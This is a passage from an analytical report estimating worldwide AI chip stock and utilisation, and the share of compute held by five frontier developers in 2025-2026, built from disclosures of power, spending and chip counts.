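An estimator could add up memory bandwidth instead of operations. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites Epoch AI data showing that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year. But those data cover only high-bandwidth memory, which is separate from the processor. Groq's chips would count as zero because they have none. They keep the model in memory on the processor, which can move 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200. Groq's sales are still too small for this omission to matter much, but a bandwidth total would need a separate entry for such chips if they became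 common.

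## From chips sold to computation performed

At their peak rate, the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 would perform about 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations in a year. The number that chips really performed in 2025 was far lower. To estimate it, we can calculate:

operations in a year = average installed stock × share still in service × 6.2 × 10²² × utilisation

One H100 running at its dense 8-bit peak for a year could perform 6.2 × 10²² operations. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes to useful work.

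### From delivery to operation

A sold chip may still have to go into a server, which then has to be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave has disclosed that it used to take about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware, and that by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Those figures presumably exclude any time the chips spent at a server maker.

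The estimate of installed stock depends heavily on the lag between shipment and use. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e and its share at 65.5%, which implies that all designers together shipped about 4.5 million. If chips take one quarter to enter use, none of those were running at the end of the year, and the installed stock was about 15.5 million. Halving the lag raises that to about 17.7 million, and doubling it lowers it to the 12 million mentioned earlier.

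A lag matters more when sales grow fast, because recent deliveries then make up more of the total. If the stock grows by the same factor every year, the installed share is:

installed share = (yearly growth factor)^(−lag in years)

| Lag | Stock grows 10% a year | Stock doubles each year | Stock grows 2.6-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 99% | 92% | 89% |
| One quarter | 98% | 84% | 79% |
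| Two quarters | 95% | 71% | 62% |

The last column matches the growth in the world's capacity in the year to mid-2026. An estimator could ignore the lag in a slow-growing industry, but here it can mean that more than a third of the chips are not yet running. The lag also matters more for companies that grow faster. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025 and Meta's about 2.8-fold. If the same range of lags applies to both, about 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of the year.

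Applying one typical lag to every chip also introduces error. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work almost at once. If cumulative sales double over that year from 10 to 20 million, all of the older 10 million chips are running by the end of it, along with a third of the newer 10 million, for a total of 13.3 million. Delaying every chip by the typical wait of one year gives only 10 million. Using the average wait of eight months gives 12.6 million, which is still too low.

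Lags also change over time. Many of Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly stood unused for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated, so the installed share was probably unusually low in the first half of that year. Late power connections can have the same effect. However, Epoch AI argues that such bottlenecks can't last long without reducing sales, since customers will eventually stop buying chips they can't switch on. This argument is reasonable for 2025, because Nvidia's sales kept growing strongly afterwards. It is much less useful for the latest quarter, because buyers may be stockpiling chips to secure their supply.

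Some chip counts may not need the correction. Amazon's figure for Trainium2 and the analysts' figures for Huawei may already count running chips. If both do, applying a one-quarter lag would wrongly remove the two companies' shipments for the last quarter of 2025, which total about 350,000 H100e, or less than 2% of the world total.

The 20 million never included Nvidia's $21 billion inventory, so there is no need to subtract it. That inventory could still become a large number of chips. Companies usually record inventory at cost, and at Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, goods that cost $21 billion would sell for about $84 billion. But some of the inventory is presumably parts and half-finished products, so nobody outside Nvidia can say how many chips were ready to ship.

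### Failed and retired chips

Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts three to six years. Its totals don't account for chip retirements, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that retirements probably have only a small effect because deployments have grown so fast.

A survival table can test this. If sales doubled every nine months and reached 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, they totaled about 13.2 million in 2025 and 5.2 million in 2024, leaving 1.6 million from 2022 and 2023. Most of these must date from 2023, when quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table assumes 0.3 million for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023.

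| Year sold | Sold (millions of H100e) | Left if chips last three years | Left if chips last two years | Left if 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

If chips last six years, none sold since 2022 have retired yet. A three-year life removes about 2% of the total, and a two-year life removes 8%. Even this pessimistic assumption changes the stock less than adding one quarter to the installation lag. The effect is small only because sales have grown. If designers had sold 5 million H100e in each of the four years, a two-year life would have removed half of the stock. Retirements will matter more if growth slows, because the large number of chips sold in 2025 will then be a bigger share of the total when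 they wear out.

The 9% in the last column comes from a Meta study of its Llama model, cited in a December 2025 SpaceDaily report. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the column counts every failure as permanent. Operators can repair some faulty hardware, and a replacement under warranty might not count as a new sale.

The same report describes a dispute about how long chips remain worth running. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, put a chip's realistic life at two or three years. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, warned that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there were few circumstances in which Hopper was still fine once Blackwell was out.

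A chip with a low resale value can still do useful work, and its owner has good reason to keep it running while the rent exceeds the running costs. In a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025, an H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour on a long contract. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 uses about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 15 cents an hour before cooling. The rent could fall by 80% and still cover the electricity, though perhaps not the staff and the building.

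A shortage of power is a better reason to retire chips early. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or about 1,210 H100e of GB200s. A company that can't get more electricity could therefore raise its computing capacity by about 75% by replacing Hopper chips with GB200s, even if the old chips still worked.

So far the evidence favours the longer estimates of chip life. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic is renting from SpaceX, holds 200,000 Hoppers and only 30,000 Blackwells. Its first 100,000 Hoppers were about 20 months old when Anthropic agreed to the deal in May 2026. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for the site and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, which suggests that Hoppers are still in demand. Long contracts also keep chips in place, and SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical. This evidence does not prove that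 an H100 will last six years, since the oldest were only about four years old in late 2026. There also seems to be no public count of how many chips from 2022 are still running.

### Averaging over a growing year

A chip that starts work in December can contribute only a month of computation to that year's total. The calculation therefore needs the average stock over the year. If the stock grows exponentially, the average is:

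average stock = (stock at end − stock at start) ÷ ln(stock at end ÷ stock at start)

If a stock grows exponentially from 10 to 20 million H100e over a year, its average for the year is 10 million ÷ ln 2 (0.693), or 14.4 million. Using the year-end figure would overstate the year's capacity by 39%. The midpoint, 15 million, is only 4% too high.

The error was larger in 2025 because the installed stock grew from about 5.0 million H100e at the start of the year to 15.5 million at the end. The starting figure is worked back from the same sales figures and, with a one-quarter lag, equals the total sold by the end of September 2024. The stock averaged 9.3 million over the year, so using the year-end stock would overstate the year's capacity by 67%, and using the 20 million sold would give more than twice the actual capacity.

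### How much of the time chips are busy

Utilisation is the share of time a chip is working multiplied by the fraction of its peak speed it reaches while working. A chip that is busy 80% of the time and runs at 30% of its peak has a utilisation of 24%. People often confuse utilisation with the share of time a chip is busy, partly because common monitoring software shows a GPU as fully utilised whenever a program is running on it, even if its matrix units are mostly waiting for data.

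There is little direct evidence about how much time chips sit idle. The 80% in the earlier CoreWeave revenue check was an assumed share of hours paid for, and a customer can pay for a chip without using it. Epoch AI doesn't model utilisation either.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When chips are that scarce, owners are unlikely to leave many idle for long. But a company that serves the public needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some will be used less at night unless the company has other work for them.

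Chip failures may reduce computation more by interrupting training runs than by removing chips from the stock. The chips in a run depend on one another's results, so a single failure can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster of that size would have about four failures a day, and one of 100,000 chips would have about 25. If each failure stopped work for ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose about 3% of its time and the larger one 17%. The ten minutes is an illustration, and operators of large clusters have a strong incentive to recover faster.

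### How fast chips run while busy

For training, the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, which divides the operations that the model's mathematics requires by the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, assumes 40%. How much computation that represents depends on which peak speed is used.

Suppose 16,000 H100s train a model with 400 billion parameters and process 2.5 million tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the chips perform 6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. That is 38% of their 16-bit peak but only 19% of their 8-bit peak. Developers who train with 16-bit numbers compare their speed with the 16-bit peak. An estimator working in H100e, which is based on the 8-bit peak, has to halve the developers' percentage, or the estimated number of operations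 will be double the true number.

For inference, benchmark results on Nvidia's website give a rough estimate of utilization. A GB300 produced 8,661 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, a model that uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is about 640 trillion operations a second, or 13% of the chip's 8-bit peak. This leaves out prompt processing, so the true figure was somewhat higher. However, Nvidia had tuned the system for the test and kept it fully loaded.

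Everyday services may have much lower utilisation. In the Vera Rubin test described earlier, the rack produced about 60 times as many tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests as with five, though it would have looked busy in both cases. An operator who wants quick answers for each user has to accept lower utilisation, and few companies publish how they make that choice.

A utilization figure measured against a chip's declared peak already includes the gap between that peak and what the chip can attain. If a chip reaches 80% of its declared peak in the best matrix tests and a training run reaches 40%, the estimator should multiply the peak by 0.40. Multiplying by 0.80 as well gives 0.32, which understates the computation by a fifth. The 0.80 belongs in the calculation only if the training figure is a share of what the chip can attain. That figure would then be 50%, and 0.80 × 0.50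 again gives 0.40.

### Operations performed in 2025

The table below shows the calculation for 2025. The average stocks follow from the sales figures and the three lags. The next three rows are assumptions. In the low and high cases, the losses come from the survival table. The middle value for speed is half of AI 2027's 40%, on the guess that the 40% refers to the 16-bit peak. The high value is the full 40%, treated as a share of the 8-bit peak.

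| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag from sale to operation | Two quarters | One quarter | Half a quarter |
| Average installed stock (H100e) | 6.9 million | 9.3 million | 10.7 million |
| Failed or retired (assumption) | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Share of time busy (assumption) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of 8-bit peak while busy (assumption) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Utilisation | 5% | 14% | 36% |
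| Operations in 2025 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

In the middle case, the average stock still in service is 9.3 million × 0.96, or about 8.9 million H100e. Running at full speed all year, it would perform 5.6 × 10²⁹ operations, and at 14% utilisation it performs 7.8 × 10²⁸. This is about a sixteenth of the 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations that every chip sold by the end of the year would perform if run at its peak for twelve months.

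The high case is hard to believe as a worldwide average. Chips that serve users, rank advertisements and run small experiments would have to average 40% of their 8-bit peak, while Nvidia's own tuned DeepSeek test reached about 13%, not counting the work of processing prompts. The low case isn't much easier to defend, because it requires half of the world's chips to be idle at any moment during a shortage. The truth is probably nearer the middle, but the low and high cases are not the bounds of a 90% interval.

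The high estimate is 12 times the low one. The lag and the losses account for a factor of 1.7, and utilisation for a factor of about 7. Even if every company disclosed exactly how many chips it had running, the estimate of operations would still be uncertain by that factor of 7. A few large operators could narrow this range considerably by publishing both their average utilisation and the peak rate they used to calculate it.

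## Using cloud spending and power disclosures to find the frontier developers' part

The five frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) rarely disclose which chips they use or how many. They are more open about their compute spending and the power their chips need, and an estimator can convert either figure into H100e.

A hyperscaler's cloud revenue is much harder to convert into compute because it combines AI with storage, databases and ordinary servers. Epoch AI notes that Oracle told investors AI accounts for only part of its cloud growth. Some AI revenue also has no fixed relation to chip-hours. Google Cloud, for example, sells access to its Gemini models as well as renting out chips. Chips that a company uses internally, which make up about half of Google's AI compute, earn no cloud revenue. Capital spending is no easier to convert,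 since it can include unrelated costs such as Amazon's warehouses.

A developer's own compute bill doesn't have these problems. There are two formulas, one for spending and one for power:

capacity = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

capacity = IT power × H100e per megawatt

A year has 8,760 hours, so renting one H100e at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. At that price, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e.

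### Testing the formulas on CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best company to test them on, because it has published GPU numbers, power and revenue.

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI treats nearly all of these GPUs as Hoppers, which made up 95% of the units Nvidia sold that year. NBC San Diego reports only that Hoppers were the majority of CoreWeave's whole fleet. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the other server parts and the network equipment use the rest. Epoch AI gets almost the same total from Nvidia's specifications, in which an H100 server needs 1,275 watts per GPU. Adding 14% for other IT equipment brings that to 1,454 watts.

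This agreement also suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power rather than total building power. If the reported figure included cooling and other building loads equal to 20% of IT power, only 1,227 watts per GPU would be left for the IT equipment, less than the server alone needs.

A megawatt runs about 680 Hoppers at 1,472 watts each. That ratio was out of date by the end of 2025 because CoreWeave had started installing the more efficient Blackwells. CoreWeave published only its power capacity for 2025, so Epoch AI assumed that the new chips matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold outside China, and estimated that the 490 megawatts added that year powered about 247,000 GPUs. That brought the whole fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, which is about 920 H100e per megawatt.

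Epoch AI's 90% interval for CoreWeave's fleet, 758,000–805,000 H100e, looks too narrow. As a check, Epoch AI applied the ratio it had estimated for Stargate Abilene, 864 H100e per megawatt, and got 734,000, which is 6% below the central estimate and outside the interval. The power figure also leaves out GPUs that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on, which would bring the total it owned to about 852,000 H100e.

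The earlier revenue check supports the fleet estimate, since CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion for 2025, which is within the 90% interval of Epoch AI's model ($4.65–5.23 billion).

Working backwards from revenue to chips is much riskier. At $2 per H100e-hour, $5.1 billion would rent about 291,000 H100e for a full year, well under half of the year-end fleet. Most of that fleet arrived during the year, and the revenue check also assumes that a fifth of the hours earned nothing and that a Blackwell rents for $3 an hour, or only about $1.20 per H100e-hour. The spending formula therefore needs the rate of spending on a particular date and a price that fits the mix of chips.

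That price can change quickly. CoreWeave (2026) reported $3.66 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power, over 200 megawatts more than a quarter earlier. That is about $9.2 million a year per megawatt. The short seller Jim Chanos gave the same figure, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If most of the chips added in 2026 were Blackwells, CoreWeave earned roughly $1 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.45 in 2025. Using the 2025 price to estimate the 2026 fleet would therefore undercount it by almost a third.

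The next error could be in the opposite direction, because treating all of CoreWeave's revenue growth as new chips would overstate the fleet. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents for older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30–50% in one quarter. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20–21 billion and, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power. That would be about $11 million of annual revenue per megawatt, a fifth more than in the third quarter.

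### OpenAI: two methods for one fleet

OpenAI disclosed power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive, and that each year's additions have the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales outside China. If H100s accounted for 60% of the power needed by the chips Nvidia sold in a year and A100s for 40%, 100 megawatts of new capacity would count as 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s.

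The spending method starts from press reports that OpenAI's cloud bills were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year and divides it by the price of a GPU-hour at the time.

| OpenAI's compute (H100e) | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

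The central estimates for 2025 are 6% apart, but for 2024 the spending method gives about a third more. One likely cause is converting yearly spending totals to a year-end rate. If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, and the estimate of 506,000 H100e implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour. If spending accelerated during 2025, a rate of $8 billion a year would also fit both yearly totals, and at the same price it would give about 400,000 H100e.

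OpenAI's bill could also include storage and other services, which would make the spending estimate too high. Rounding may contribute too, and it matters more for the earlier year because an error of 50 megawatts is 8% of 0.6 gigawatts but less than 3% of 1.9 gigawatts.

The choice of method affects the estimate of OpenAI's compute growth more than the estimate of its total compute at the end of 2025. Its compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power method and 3.2-fold according to the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published the power figures itself, and this preference seems right.

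The main doubt about the power method is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure measures IT power or the power of whole buildings. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it measures IT power. If it measures whole buildings, Epoch AI divides it by 1.1–1.7, the ratio of a building's total power to its IT power. At 1.7, OpenAI would have had only about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

IT power is the more common measure in the industry, and rental prices also support reading the disclosure as IT power. If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. With only 1 million H100e, it would have been paying about $2.70 per H100e-hour, whereas the SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 implies $1.30–1.60 for Nvidia chips on long contracts. But Epoch AI chose the IT reading partly because it agreed better with the spending estimate, so the close match for 2025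 isn't fully independent evidence.

### Anthropic: a competitor's figure and a mixed fleet

Anthropic hasn't published its power capacity. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate its competitor's capacity, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic also rents three kinds of chips, which complicates the conversion from power to compute. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt runs about 754 H100e of Amazon's Trainium2, or about 977 H100e of Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. It assumes Trainium2 uses 52% of the power, which gives an average of about 865 H100e per megawatt. The resulting total is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84–1.72 million.

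The estimate depends less on the mix of chips than on the power figure. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, while the highest power figure is nearly twice the lowest.

The assumed share also fits what Epoch AI knows about Amazon's sites. If Anthropic used all the capacity of the two Trainium2 campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, it had about 670,000 H100e there, which would need around 0.9 gigawatts. This power is 64% of the memo's total, near the top of Epoch AI's range of 35–70%.

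Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than its power figure does. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, although the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's possible explanations include cheaper chips and a fleet that grew mostly late in the year.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing makes it possible to check the second explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The second quarter of 2026 accounted for $5.6 billion of this, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds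 that the bill for that quarter had risen 300% in a year. From these figures we can work out four quarters:

| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.93 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.35 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |

If spending grew steadily between the middle two rows, the 2025 total would be $6.7 billion, almost exactly the figure in the press, and Anthropic would have been spending at a rate of about $11.6 billion a year at the end of 2025. That is still just under half of OpenAI's rate, so late growth explains only a small part of the difference.

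At the $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour from the SemiAnalysis survey, $11.6 billion would rent 830,000–1.02 million H100e. Anthropic would have to have paid about $1.10 on average for its fleet to be 1.19 million. That is plausible, since Trainium2 and TPUs cost less than Nvidia's chips for the same computing power. But unless those discounts were large, the true number is more likely in the lower half of Epoch AI's interval.

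For 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure, so it used spending alone. It estimated annualized spending of $3.58 billion at year-end and a price of $1.95 an hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. The increase from that to the 1.19 million estimated for the end of 2025 suggests that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025. This growth rate is unreliable because the two estimates come from different methods and, at least for 2025, the spending method gives a lower result than the power method.

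### Google DeepMind and Meta: taking a share of the parent's chips

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI laboratories use, so there is no cloud bill to convert. Epoch AI starts from the parent company's chips:

laboratory's compute = chips the parent owns × share in operation × laboratory's share

It estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 69% were in operation, or about 3.42 million. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of its "ML compute" went to Google Cloud in 2025. She didn't say whether that meant half of the power, the cost or the computing capacity.

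DeepMind's models use some of both halves:

- In the Cloud half, DeepMind's share is the compute that runs Gemini for business customers. Outside companies rent much of the rest. Epoch AI thinks that Google had less business demand for its models than Anthropic or OpenAI, and that Anthropic needed less than 1 million H100e to serve all its users. Running Gemini for businesses therefore probably took less than 1 million too. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of this half at 35%, with an interval of 20–61%.
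- In the other half, DeepMind's share covers its research, the Gemini chatbot for consumers and the AI answers in Google Search. Advertising, translation, maps and other products use the rest. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 57%, with an interval of 40–81%.

Averaging the two shares gives DeepMind 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01–2.55 million.

The evidence for the second share is thin. Alphabet spent about $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that it says mainly covers shared AI research, equal to nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget. But this category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. If none of that training ran in the Cloud half, it would use 80% of the other half, leaving only 20% for everything else, including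 Google's consumer products. Epoch AI points out this tension but can't resolve it.

For Meta, Epoch AI estimates 2.31 million H100e owned and 1.72 million in operation. The laboratory's share depends on how much went to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes these systems, but this limits the laboratory's share only weakly. If 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% to the core business, the core business could have included all of the 30% that didn't go to AI. Recommenders would then have received only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the AI part.

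Analysts' remarks suggest a roughly even split. Epoch AI uses a 52% share for the laboratory, with an interval of 33–81%, which it calls "pretty rough".

Meta also began renting compute in late 2025, in deals worth perhaps $7–8 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Little of that compute seems to have been running at the end of the year. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, around a third of the full rate of its contract. Epoch AI adds 91,000 H100e for rented compute, which brings its estimate for the laboratory to 996,000 H100e (606,000–1.64 million).

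DeepMind's and Meta's intervals are the widest of the five, and better chip counts would barely narrow them. Even if we knew Google was running exactly 3.42 million H100e, uncertainty about DeepMind's share would still leave a range of about 1.1–2.3 million.

### SpaceXAI: an owner that rents out its chips

SpaceXAI's estimate for 2025 is the most certain because SpaceX has disclosed the chips at its main sites. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, bringing the total to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the chance that some of the second phase was also running by the end of the year at one in three.

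SpaceXAI also rented some compute. According to SpaceX's accounts, the cost of "infrastructure and cloud computing" in its AI segment rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Some of that was presumably depreciation of SpaceX's own equipment, so Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI spent $1–2 billion a year on rented compute. At $2 per H100e per hour, that would rent 57,000–114,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses a wider range of 30,000–120,000 to cover both rented compute and smaller sites.

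Epoch AI's methodology gives a total of 635,000 H100e, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with the other developers.

Since May 2026, SpaceX's disclosures have been less useful for estimating SpaceXAI's compute. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, but Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which left about 1.1 million or less for SpaceXAI. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs starting in October, probably Blackwells totaling about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month.

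That price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what the 2025 survey suggests. At $1.50 an hour, the spending formula would convert Google's payments to 840,000 H100e instead of 280,000. Google doesn't own these chips either, so Epoch AI's method for DeepMind, which starts from the chips Google owns, will miss any of them that DeepMind uses.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI could reach about $3.1 billion a month, with full delivery expected in December 2026. At $1.50 per H100e per hour, that would pay for 2.8 million H100e, more than the roughly 2.1 million Epoch AI expects at both sites by early 2027. At Google's price, it would pay for about 940,000. Subtracting those 940,000 and Google's 280,000 from the 2.1 million would leave SpaceXAI about 900,000 H100e, less than it had in mid-2026, even though SpaceX would own far more.

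### What counts as frontier use

Epoch AI counts the compute that the five developers use for research, training and inference. It acknowledges that it has no precise definition of a frontier use, and it is unclear, for example, whether video and image generators count. Three choices affect the result more than this ambiguity does.

Epoch AI counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell a developer's models in its estimate for Anthropic, but not in its estimate for OpenAI. Cloud companies' share of Anthropic's revenue was $360 million in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers roughly $1 billion in sales through them. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so those sales probably used only about 10% of its compute. The compute Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models may have equaled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and including it would add as many as 440,000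 H100e to the OpenAI estimate.

The case for leaving out Microsoft's part of the compute is now stronger because, under terms renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue from it.

Advertising and recommendation make a bigger difference. Counting all the AI that Google and Meta run for their own products would add about 1.6 million H100e to the frontier total. Epoch AI excludes this compute where it can, but the boundary is unclear because DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising.

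Estimating how much compute developers have for improving their models also requires separating research from inference. OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between them in 2025, so only about 870,000 of its 1.74 million H100e went to research and training. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. These shares of spending match shares of H100e only if both kinds of work use equally expensive chips.

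A developer can move chips between workloads. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the split at any moment depends partly on customer demand.

### The frontier share of the world total

| Developer | Main evidence | Estimate for the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
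| Google DeepMind | Share of Google's chips | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A competitor's power figure | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Share of Meta's chips | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Chips at known sites | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's estimate is slightly higher than DeepMind's, but their ranking is uncertain because DeepMind's interval extends well above and below OpenAI's estimate.

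The 30% probably understates the frontier share, because it compares chips that developers could use with all chips sold, including those still waiting for installation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running and the share is 38%. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running. Google's and Meta's running fleets would also be smaller, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million and gives a share of around 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute still holds in this case, but narrowly.

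The total also depends on which developers it includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far. It leaves out the leading Chinese laboratories, which are competitive in capabilities despite having less compute, and the models that Microsoft and Amazon develop for themselves. The remaining 70% of chips sold therefore includes some used for frontier work, as well as chips used for advertising systems, by smaller developers or for scientific models, and chips that weren't yet running.

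The same methods give the five developers about 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024, or 22% of the 6.8 million sold by then. Their share seems to have grown by around two-fifths in a year. It probably did grow, but the size of the increase is doubtful. Using the spending method for OpenAI in both years gives a rise from 23% to 30%, and part of that rise comes from the change of method for Anthropic.

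### What the 2026 disclosures add

Anthropic's $5.6 billion bill for the second quarter of 2026 equals $22.4 billion a year, which would rent 1.7 million H100e at $1.50 per H100e-hour. Counting known additions gives a similar number. Anthropic started from 1.19 million H100e and gained about 280,000 at Colossus 1 and about 200,000 at the Indiana campus in the first half of the year, for a total of about 1.67 million. This count leaves out part of Colossus 2 and any other new capacity.

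The match may be partly luck. Anthropic probably paid SpaceX far more than $1.50, which would make the spending estimate too high, and less than that for Trainium2 and TPUs, which would make it too low. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't help settle this because it gives neither gigawatts nor a breakdown by chip.

Less is known about OpenAI's compute in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts put both OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. At the 2025 ratio of about 920 H100e per megawatt, OpenAI would have 4.6–5.5 million H100e. If all the new capacity were Blackwells, the total would be closer to 5.3–6.7 million. Both ranges depend on forecasts, and a delay at one large site could make them too high.

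Commitments for later years are a poor guide to current capacity. Forlini puts Anthropic's at $542–567 billion, while Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals and gets about $782–807 billion. The totals probably differ because they include different leases and conditional deals. Some contracts last up to 20 years, much of the capacity won't arrive until 2027 or later, and Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

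## Combining the parts, their errors and the checks

The chip families add up to about 20.4 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about 21.2 million with an allowance for chips the count leaves out. The error in that total is harder to estimate, because several of the parts rely on the same evidence and could all be wrong in the same direction.

### The total at the end of 2025

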